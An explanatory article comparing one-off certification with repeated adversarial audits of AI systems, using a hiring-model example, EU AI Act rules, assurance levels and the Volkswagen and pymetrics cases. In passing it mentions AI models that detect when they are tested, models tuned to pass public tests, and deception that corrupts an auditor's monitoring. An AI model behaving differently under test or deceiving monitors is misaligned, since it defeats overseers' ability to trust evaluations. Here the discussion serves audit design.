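# Repeated adversarial audits with fixes compared with one-off certification of AI systems

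## Two ways to audit an AI system

An auditor of an AI system checks the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims or criteria and reports a judgement. Some audits are voluntary, as when a company hires an outside firm to test a model before release. Others follow from legal requirements. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent "bias audit" of automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to show that they are accurate and robust before selling them.

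In a one-off certification, an assessor checks an AI system once against a fixed standard and issues a certificate if it passes. In a repeated audit with fixes, the auditor attacks the system and reports the problems, the developer (the auditee) changes the system, and the auditor tests it again, sometimes over several rounds. This gives the auditee a history of problems and repairs.

### Terms

Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Even one of these terms can refer to different tasks. Red-teaming means adversarial testing, a search for cases in which a system or a claim about it fails. It can be used to discover harms nobody foresaw, which calls for a broad group of testers who are free to choose what they try. It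 can also be used to check whether a particular safeguard is good enough, and that requires specialists and a protocol.

"Assurance" has two meanings. In financial auditing it is the confidence that investors and regulators can take from an independent examiner's opinion, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies that meaning to AI. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) instead distinguish assurance from audit. They say an audit looks at a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tends to be punitive, while assurance also covers the process that produced those outcomes, runs throughout development and aims to help. A repeated audit with fixes would be closer to assurance by this definition. But most people call both designs audits, so it is simpler to use "assurance" for the confidence that an audit gives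 outsiders.

Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a system or organisation has met a standard. Conformity assessment, a term from product law, is the process of showing that a product meets specified requirements. The developer may carry out this assessment itself for most systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, including hiring tools.

Auditors differ in how independent they are of the auditee. An internal auditor works for the auditee. A contracted auditor belongs to an outside firm that the auditee hires and pays. A third-party auditor is an outsider with no ties that could bias their judgement, though definitions vary. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* classes outside contractors with internal auditors unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest exist, and it uses a separate label, "collaborative audit", for cases such as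 the academic audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics. Kim and colleagues define a third party more loosely, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Bogen focuses on whether the developer controls which systems are open to inquiry, what the auditor may ask, and whether the findings are released.

### The steps of each design

A certification starts from a standard, usually written by someone other than the assessor, that defines what the system must do and how to measure it. The assessor tests the system against the standard and issues a certificate if it passes. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes a version of this called the criterion audit. Its criteria are public and precise enough for an auditor to decide unambiguously whether the evidence satisfies each one. The auditors are accredited, and at least part of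 the result is public. The auditor may test the system directly or check evidence from tests that the auditee ran. Checking the auditee's evidence is cheaper for a large company with its own audit team, but it leaves more room for rubber-stamping.

A repeated audit starts with a scope, which defines the system, the claims about it and the kinds of attack that the audit covers. The auditor then attacks the system and reports each specific problem, with evidence, as a finding. The developer's response is the remediation, and the auditor's test of whether it worked is the retest. The cycle may repeat before the audit closes with a report. Much of the labour goes into the first attack, because the auditor has to work out what to try and why the result counts as a failure. The practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of people and AI agents auditing generative AI together,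 wanted to save that work and rerun the same attack after a fix. Software engineers call such a saved test a regression test.

### The four-fifths rule

US hiring practice offers a standard simple enough to show both designs at work. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom a hiring procedure selects. Dividing one group's rate by the rate of the most successful group gives the selection-rate ratio:

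ratio = (selected ÷ applicants in the group) ÷ (selected ÷ applicants in the group with the highest rate)

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group, whether or not the employer intended it. The rule dates from 1978 federal guidelines, which allow exceptions. According to their text in the federal code (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), a ratio above 0.80 may still amount to adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", while a ratio below 0.80 may not if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

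The guidelines lost their official standing in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed them from its own hiring regulations. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a report from the human-resources association SHRM. The rescission does not end employers' liability for disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and an agency cannot repeal. The 0.80 figure still works as an example of a fixed threshold.

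### One hiring model, audited both ways

Suppose a company sells a model that screens job applications. An auditor runs it on 2,000 test applications from qualified applicants, half of them men and half women. Of these applicants, 100 men and 300 women have taken a career break of more than a year. The numbers are invented.

| Applicants selected | First version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a career break (100) | 15 | 40 |
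| Men without one (900) | 485 | 485 |
| Women with a career break (300) | 45 | 120 |
| Women without one (700) | 315 | 315 |
| Selection rate, men | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Selection rate, women | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Certification requires a ratio of at least 0.80. The first version scores 0.72 and fails. The assessor doesn't have to explain why, so the developer works out on its own that the model penalizes career breaks, which are more common among the women. The developer changes the model and applies again. The new version scores 0.83, and the assessor issues a certificate.

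The repeated audit tests the developer's claim that the model treats equally qualified men and women alike. The auditor measures the same 0.72 and looks for the cause. It takes 200 CVs that the model had accepted, inserts a fourteen-month break into each and changes nothing else. The model now rejects 140 of them, which is the first finding. The developer retrains the model. When the auditor repeats the attack, the model rejects only 40 of the 200, and the overall ratio rises to 0.83. The auditor then tries a similar change, turning two years of full-time work in each CV into part-time work, and the model rejects 90 of the 200. This second finding is still open when the auditor writes the report.

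Members of the public who look up the certificate learn that a named version of the model met a named standard on a given date. They don't learn about the earlier failure, unless the scheme publishes failures, or about how the model handles part-time work, which nobody tested. Readers of the audit report learn about both, as well as what caused the original problem and how far the fix reduced it. Unless someone set a threshold beforehand, the report gives no verdict, and readers must decide for themselves whether a model with one repaired fault and one open fault is fit to use. They also can't easily compare the model with a rival product whose auditor tried other attacks. If the contract keeps the report private, the public learns nothing from the audit.

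The 0.83 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a gap of nine percentage points between two groups of 1,000 is about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. Under the old guidelines, an agency could still have treated the gap as adverse impact if it judged that the gap mattered in practice. A certifier applying only the 0.80 line would have had no reason to consider whether it did.

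### Schemes that mix the two

Few real schemes match either description exactly. They vary in how many rounds they run, who sees the findings, what becomes public and what happens after a failure. A scheme can resemble certification in one respect and a repeated audit in another.

In computer security, a client pays penetration testers to break into its systems and list the weaknesses they used. The client repairs those weaknesses, and the testers try them again. A management-system certificate, by contrast, covers an organisation's procedures rather than a particular product. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The certificate normally runs for three years, and the certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once a year to check that the organisation still follows the procedures.

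| Scheme | Rounds | Who sees the findings | What is public | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off certification | One | Assessor and auditee | The certificate | No certificate |
| Repeated audit with fixes | Several | Auditor and auditee, sometimes the public | A report, if the contract allows it | Remediation and a retest |
| Penetration test with retest | Usually two | Tester and client | Usually nothing, sometimes a summary letter for customers | Repairs, at the client's discretion |
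| Management-system certificate | A first audit, then yearly visits | Certifier and auditee | The certificate and its scope | Correction by a deadline, or loss of the certificate |

Recent proposals for AI combine the two kinds of audit in other ways. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) used a certification catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to guide repairs to a model that reads emotions from faces. The researchers assessed the model and found that they lacked the data to judge its fairness across demographic groups. They then improved it and completed the catalogue again for reliability and fairness, but did not have time to cover other dimensions that also carried medium risk. The scheme repeats its assessments, as a repeated audit does, and uses a certification questionnaire, but it has no outside auditor.

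*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is closer to pure certification. Its thresholds never change, and the assessor samples the system again whenever the developer materially updates it or puts it to a new use, regardless of who asked for the change or why.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an adversarial audit that ends in a verdict, with no repairs to the system along the way. At each step the auditor picks a subgroup of cases, draws one, scores the system's response and updates a running measure of evidence that the system has a failure. The measure starts at 1. If it rises above 1/α, where α is the rate of false alarms the auditor will tolerate (for a rate of 5% the threshold is 20), the audit stops with a detected failure. After a minimum number of cases, the auditor also tracks a second measure, of evidence for a pass, and the system passes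 if that one crosses the threshold first.

It is hard to say how common each arrangement is in AI, but *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) gives a partial count. It is a scoping review, a survey of what the literature on a topic contains. Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on system integration audits, which examine how an AI system works together with other components, its users and its surroundings. In 38 of the 58 (65.5%), the audit was only a concept or proposal. Fewer than 5% of the 58 cited an established standard or certification, and nearly three-quarters used internal auditing.

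Of the 58 documents, 20 describe audits that give a pass, a fail or some other discrete result. Such a verdict is supposed to rest on a fixed standard, but at most two of the 58 can have cited an established one. The auditors in nearly all of those 20 must therefore have set the threshold themselves or taken it from a less settled source. The review is a limited guide to current practice because its searches ended in November 2024, covered mainly academic databases and included only one class of audit. A commercial auditor's unpublished work would not appear in it.

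### The case for each design

The argument for repeated audits with fixes has four premises.

1. Repeated rounds of attack find real problems, including some that no standard mentions.
2. Developers fix the problems that auditors report to them.
3. The fixes hold beyond the reported cases. In the hiring example, a model that no longer rejects the auditor's 200 altered CVs also stops rejecting real applicants with career breaks.
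4. The auditor's judgement stays unbiased through the rounds, although the auditor now has a hand in the system it is judging.

If all four conditions hold, the system is safer at the end than at the start, and outsiders can believe the auditor's final report. The first three support the claim of improvement, and the fourth makes the report credible.

The argument for certification has three.

1. A fixed standard makes results comparable. Two hiring models with ratios of 0.72 and 0.83 on the same test stand in a clear order, whoever ran it.
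2. Neither side can negotiate a fixed standard. The auditee knows the threshold before the test and has nothing to bargain over afterwards.
3. A verdict has a clear consequence. A regulator can keep a product that fails off the market, and a buyer can write the certificate into a contract.

If these conditions hold, people with no technical knowledge of the system can act on the result, and a developer has a reason to meet the standard before the assessment.

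## What a pass/fail certificate shows and when it expires

An assessor tests a system on a limited number of cases, but the people who rely on the certificate care about all later cases. The number of cases tested limits what they can infer from a pass, and this limit is easy to calculate.

### What a clean result can establish

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of the cases it meets in use, and that an assessor tests it on n cases picked at random from that use. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

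(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would turn up a failure. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. To say that, the assessor would need to know how common good and bad systems were before the test.

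After 300 clean tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a system that handles a million cases would fail 10,000 times. The real number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 10,000. An assessor needs 30,000 clean tests to lower the limit to one failure in 10,000 uses, and three million to lower it to one in a million. A single failure among the original 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

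### False passes and false fails

A certifier has to turn these numbers into a rule. If the standard requires a failure rate below 1%, one possible rule is to pass a system that has no failures in 300 tests. Another is to run 1,000 tests and allow up to four failures.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 300 tests, no failures | Chance of passing: 1,000 tests, up to 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
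| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% | Below 0.01% |

Both rules keep false passes rare, but the shorter test does so by rejecting many good systems. A system with a 0.1% failure rate, a tenth of what the standard allows, still has a 26% chance of being rejected. The longer test rarely rejects such a system, but it rejects a system with a 0.5% failure rate more often than not, even though that is half the allowed rate. The certifier can reduce these false fails by testing more or by accepting more false passes.

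Both kinds of error are most common close to the threshold. In the hiring example, a model with a true selection-rate ratio of 0.79 would reach 0.80 on the 2,000-application test roughly 40% of the time. If it fails, its developer can apply again and may pass by chance. This problem grows when an audit has several rounds.

### When use differs from the test

The 3/n limit holds only if real use resembles the test sample. Suppose that 15 of the 300 test applicants, or 5%, have foreign qualifications, and that the model handles all 15 correctly. Fifteen clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% in that group. If the model mishandled 18% of these applicants and no others, its overall failure rate would be 0.9%, within the 1% limit. If a hospital then buys the model and half of its applicants have foreign qualifications, the overall rate rises to 9%, even though the model is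 unchanged and the certificate still names the right version.

The tests also have to be independent of each other. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to 300.

Attackers cause a different problem because they don't pick cases at random. A safeguard that fails on one prompt in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing a 300-prompt test, but someone who can automate tens of thousands of attempts will probably find a prompt that works and can then reuse it. To learn whether a system can be made to fail, assessors have to search for failures, as they do in adversarial testing. The number they find this way is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet one, so assessors have to estimate that rate by sampling.

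### Models, systems and companies

The statistics above apply only to what the assessor tested, which may be less than the buyer thinks the certificate covers. The narrowest thing an assessor can test is a model version, which is one fixed set of the numbers a model learns in training. The assessor can identify it exactly and repeat the test later. But most people use a deployed system, in which the developer has combined the model with standing instructions, filters, data sources and tools.

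In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, and warn that a result for one system or configuration can mislead people about another. In what they call configuration drift, the model stays the same while the company relaxes a filter, adds a tool or sends some users to a different model. Any of these changes can affect how easily people can misuse the system. A company may also run dozens of models, some only internally, and an audit of its best-behaved public product gives little information about the rest.

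A certificate can also cover a company's management process. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation does these things. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for any product, so the 3/n calculation does not apply. A company that follows its procedures can hold the certificate and still sell a poor hiring model. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so buyers need to read its scope.

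The three-year certificate begins with a two-stage audit, in which auditors review documents and readiness and then check actual practice. In yearly surveillance visits they check only part of the management system, and they must complete a full recertification audit before the three years run out.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers must show that their audit teams understand AI and its risks, and must allow enough time for the audit. These requirements should make ISO/IEC 42001 certificates more consistent.

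### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU AI Act mainly covers AI systems, though its conformity assessment also covers the developer's quality management. Either the developer or a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state, carries out the assessment. On the European Commission's pages, *Article 43* divides high-risk systems by use, and *Article 44* limits how long a notified body's certificate can last.

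| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification of people | The developer or a notified body if the developer has applied the EU's harmonised standards in full; otherwise a notified body | Four years, if a notified body issues one | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring | The developer | None, because no notified body takes part | 2 December 2027 |
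| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires | Five years, if a notified body issues one | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for hiring and the other listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the legislators postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. As of December 2026, the Act has not yet required any developer to complete a high-risk conformity assessment, and there is no record of how well these assessments work.

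Self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, has few steps. According to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, the developer verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The developer of a hiring model therefore decides whether its own model passes. No notified body issues a certificate, so the decision has no fixed expiry date.

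In either case, a substantial modification ends the assessment's validity, and the system needs a new one. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A customer or anyone else who makes such a change takes on the developer's duties.

How much change it takes is unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, works through changes to a hiring system. Using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, with new data and a new video-analysis feature, would probably count. CERRE treats several smaller changes as open questions:

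- retraining the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy between groups;
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings;
- replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial modifications. This will depend partly on the developer, because a change that the initial assessment planned for does not count. As CERRE points out, developers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment.

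Under general EU product guidance, the assessor of a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This works well for a machine with a new guard. It is harder to apply to a retrained model, because retraining can change behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change, and the only way to find out is to rerun the old tests.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan that the initial assessment covered, so that assessment remains valid. The second system now receives scores that differ from those used to validate it, so it may give worse warnings even though its vendor has changed nothing.

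After selling the system, the developer must collect and analyse data on its performance, following a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. Monitoring can reveal the kind of shift in use that raised the failure rate from 0.9% to 9% in the example above. But the developer runs the monitoring and may have to pay for a new assessment if it reports poor results.

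The law also gives developers a reason not to redesign old systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A developer who finds a fault in an exempt system in 2028 may choose a small patch over a redesign that would work better but make the system subject to the whole Act.

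### Live certification

A fixed expiry date is a crude way to decide when a certificate should lapse, because four years is too long for a system that changes every week and perhaps needlessly short for one that never changes. Brundage and colleagues propose tying a certificate to validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the audit's conclusion to hold, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. In live certification, the company keeps a record of these facts up to date. After a material change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed the change.

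They also match the frequency of checks to the rate of change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an auditor might examine them in depth once or twice a year. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated tests would monitor the parts that can change daily, such as filter settings and the system's responses to a standard set of prompts.

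The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company's claims without verifying them.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to one system, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
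| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some view inside key systems; internal records; staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that the designers don't know about | Several million dollars a year |

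Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027, given large investments. They recommend AAL-1 as a general minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work at organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in demand for audits.

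The levels clarify what a "pass" means by indicating how much access and time the auditors had. In the proposal's sample AAL-1 conclusion, auditors who queried a system from outside for three weeks found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-3 auditor with full access for several years might reach the opposite conclusion about the same system, even if neither auditor made a mistake.

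Live certification requires a definition of "material change", and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on one for AI. If every change counted, a company that adjusts its filters weekly would invalidate a three-week audit before it was finished. If only a new model version counted, the certificate would stay valid through most configuration drift. Automated tests can partly address this problem by rechecking the system after each small change, though they cover only the failures that somebody has already thought to test for.

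### When certification becomes repeated auditing

Repeating a certification test doesn't turn it into a repeated audit. If the certifier of the hiring model reruns the same 2,000 applications every month and suspends the certificate whenever the ratio drops below 0.80, each certificate lasts a month, but the developer still gets only a number and has to work out the repairs alone.

The change comes when the findings from one round influence what the next round tests. In the hiring audit, for example, the auditor tested part-time work only after seeing the fix for career breaks.

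By this measure, the EU's certificates stay close to certification. A notified body that finds a system no longer compliant can give the developer a deadline to correct it instead of withdrawing the certificate, but the requirements stay the same. The assurance levels come closer to repeated audits. AAL-3 auditors have the authority to examine any area of concern, so they can investigate further when they find a problem. At every level, Brundage and colleagues expect the auditor and the company to collaborate, with a chance to fix problems before publication. Even a three-week AAL-1 audit can therefore become a repeated audit if the auditor tests the fixes and looks for related faults.

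### Volkswagen's diesel software

A current certificate for an unchanged product can still be worthless if the product behaves differently during the test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. According to a September 2015 notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software identified the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls in full during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

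Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped. A car tested 300 times would have passed every time, and the results would have been sound evidence only of how it performed on rollers. No condition for the certificate's validity would have lapsed either, because the cars on the road were the ones the EPA had certified.

A different kind of test exposed the fraud. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested updated cars in May 2015 and found the fix had made little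 difference. The EPA and the California regulator then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the results, and in September it admitted to the software behind the fraud.

Certification alone missed the problem for about six years, until an independent road test and a retest after the supposed repair exposed it. The company answered those findings with excuses for more than a year, then confessed when regulators withheld the certificate it needed to sell the next year's cars.

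Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests. An AI developer can unintentionally get a milder version of the same result by adjusting a model until it does well on a public test, and some models can detect that they are being tested without having been designed to. The EU responded to the cheating in cars by adding road tests on varying routes from 2017. These are harder to cheat than laboratory tests, but weather and traffic make their results less exact and harder to compare, so the EU had to add a margin to the legal limit.

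### What certification does better

A fixed test is hardest to replace when buyers want to compare products. Ranking products by the number of faults that different auditors found would penalize developers who hired more thorough auditors. A common test avoids this problem, although sampling error makes small differences unreliable. A buyer can act on the difference between ratios of 0.72 and 0.83 but shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 0.82 and 0.83. For the most capable general-purpose models, this advantage is mostly theoretical so far, because Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set of criteria detailed enough to audit them all against.

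A fixed test is also cheap to repeat. Building a good one may be expensive, but many developers can share the cost, and running 300 cases through a hiring model takes little time. Few small vendors could afford $300,000 for an AAL-1 audit. For a narrow product whose failures are well understood and not very harmful, finding the extra problems an auditor would catch may not be worth that much.

The certification process also has a definite end, whereas an auditor can always propose another attack. The hiring audit in the earlier example ended with a fault unresolved. Once a developer has a certificate, it can sign contracts and plan a launch. If a notified body suspends, restricts or withdraws a certificate under the AI Act, it must give reasons, and the developer can appeal.

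If a law refers to a published standard, developers know in advance what they have to do. Under the AI Act, a system that meets the harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. This certainty depends on the standards being ready, and the EU postponed its deadlines partly because they weren't.

The last advantage of a pass/fail threshold is that it leaves the company and the auditor little to bargain over after the test. In a repeated audit, they can argue about how serious a finding is, whether a repair is good enough and how the report should describe it, and the company usually knows its system better than the auditor does. Certification still involves bargaining, but it happens before the test. Companies can lobby the committees that write the standard and set the scope of the assessment to exclude awkward uses. A scheme can publish both the standard and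 the scope so that outsiders can judge the result.

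## How an auditor can work with a developer and stay critical

An auditor who spends weeks with a developer depends on it for code, data and explanations, and may start to see the system as the developer does. An adversarial stance guards against this by obliging the auditor to look for evidence against the developer's claims. In the hiring example, running 200 ordinary CVs through the model would have revealed little about how it treats career breaks. Inserting a break into each CV was a test that could show the claim of equal treatment to be false.

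Staying critical doesn't require hostility. An auditor who wants the developer to fail may exaggerate a small fault, or stop at the first embarrassing result without finding its cause. Auditors have a duty to look for contrary evidence, and also to report when a serious search finds none.

The auditor can also work from inside the company. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* describes how one group at Northeastern University has audited some companies without their knowledge or permission and others with their consent. Outside auditors have no obligations to the company, but they can test only the parts of a system they can access. An auditor with the source code can check every way a biased model might get released.

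### What the two sides can share

Whether cooperation weakens an audit depends on what the two sides cooperate over.

| Cooperation over | What the company may do | What the auditor should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Supply code, data and staff time | The choice of samples, and a record of refusals |
| Scope | Negotiate it before testing starts | The right to reject a scope that avoids the main claim, and to publish what it leaves out |
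| Method | Explain how the system works | The choice of tests, and secrecy about them until they are over |
| Conclusions | Correct factual errors and reply in writing | The judgement |
| Publication | Remove trade secrets and ask for a short delay | The final text and the decision to publish |

Access is the easiest of these to share, because more access usually helps the auditor attack the system more effectively. The main danger is that the developer picks samples that make the system look good.

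Scope is harder because the company and the auditor have to settle it together. The company needs to know what it is agreeing to, and the auditor needs a claim precise enough to test. But the company can propose a claim it already knows will survive the audit. If the auditor accepts that claim, readers need to see what the audit excluded next to the verdict.

The auditor should control the test methods, since a developer who knows the tests can prepare for them, even without meaning to cheat. The auditor should also decide the conclusions. If the auditor has misread a log, the developer should point that out, but it shouldn't help decide how serious a fault is.

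A developer's veto over publication does the most damage. If developers can block unfavourable reports, the public will see only favourable ones, and readers will learn very little even from those that are honest.

### The pymetrics audit

The best-documented attempt to work with a developer and stay critical is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a start-up that screened job applicants for large employers. Applicants played twelve online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like the employer's best current staff. The company claimed that every model it deployed complied with the four-fifths rule.

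The company checked this before deployment with a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and gender. If a model broke the rule on these players, its data scientists looked for another, and deployed nothing if they found none that complied.

A Northeastern team tested the claim in the summer of 2020 and reported the results to the company in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). The team published a shorter account, written with company staff, in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues).

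The auditors spent a day with pymetrics employees and received internal manuals and the source code. The code came as eight notebooks, files that combine a program with its results. One was a blank template, six came from recent client projects, and one came from a finished project and included its data. The company chose five of the six client notebooks and said it chose them at random. The auditors worked on a cloud computer that pymetrics set up and paid for. At the end, they watched a data scientist train and deploy a model so they could confirm that the code they had studied was the code in use. They acknowledged that they were still assuming the company's good faith.

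The auditors told pymetrics which part of the product they would examine and that they might use fake data, but not which tests they planned. When they needed technical help or more data, they didn't explain why.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Reading the code | Yes, for two genders and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do models use race or gender as an input? | Checking the training data | No |
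| Can a client's corrupt data get a biased model past the check? | Attacks with malicious datasets | No attack worked |
| Can an employee release a biased model? | Reviewing the code and the approval process | The code allows it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer make it difficult |
| Does the preparation of the data distort the check? | Comparing seven ways to fill in missing values | Some distortion, with no substantive effect on compliance |

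The auditors designed their attacks around an imagined client that wanted a biased model and could falsify the data about its own staff. Such a client might submit only white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as 50 people. The auditors built datasets that over-represented white men, and others that were too small or badly unbalanced. Each time, the software either failed to produce a compliant model and stopped, or found one that passed the check despite the bad data.

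The auditors came closest to finding a fault when they examined how pymetrics handled missing values. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median for all players. Black players had more gaps than other groups, so more of their data reflected typical players' behaviour instead of their own. The auditors took 8,120 players with complete records, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values, and filled them in again by seven methods. The company's method reproduced the original values least accurately. But when the auditors retested the company's model on data filled in by the better methods, it still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, a range that includes the 50th and 70th percentiles clients typically used.

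The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits of their scope. Neither account mentions any change the company made in response, or any retest. The audit is therefore good evidence that a team can attack a system with its developer's help, but it provides no evidence about repairs.

Pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to the university. Every instalment arrived before the auditors delivered their findings, so the company could not withhold money over a bad result. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also signed an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors. This agreement protected the company's secrets but did not protect the public, because Wilson could still take a job at pymetrics.

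The contract kept only source code, data and internal manuals confidential. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it in public. The company could review the auditors' documents, but the auditors had the final say and could publish unfavourable results. At the company's request, though, they removed one section of their report, on how pymetrics trains its models. Wilson put the contract, the budget and the rest of the report online.

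### Objections to the audit

The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule, the choice of racial and gender categories, or the decision to test models only after training. They also agreed not to examine combined groups such as Black women. They didn't test whether the games predict job performance. Wilson said in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that he did not feel "entirely qualified" to do that.

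Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, objected that the company had funded the research and supplied the criteria. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* raises a related worry about audits in general, that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen a system's objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation".

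Wilson and colleagues had already given several replies in the joint paper. They wrote that regulators had proposed the four-fifths rule themselves, and that an auditor needs a clear criterion to test against. The company had wanted to look at combined groups, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might have exposed it to legal dispute. If only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for free.

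These are good reasons for testing the claim that pymetrics made, but they don't make the claim any broader, and a company can easily leave out the exclusions when it talks about its audit. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, the chief executive of pymetrics cited the audit as a check that its tests had no disparate impact on race or gender. That description omits that the auditors never looked at the company's tests of models already in use.

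According to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), HireVue, another hiring-software company, announced in a press release that an audit had found its software to "work as advertised", although the auditors had examined only a test for early-career candidates. Critics called it a publicity stunt, and HireVue replied that it had made the full report available. A right to publish the report is not much use if most people read only the press release, so the contract should also cover how the company may summarise the result.

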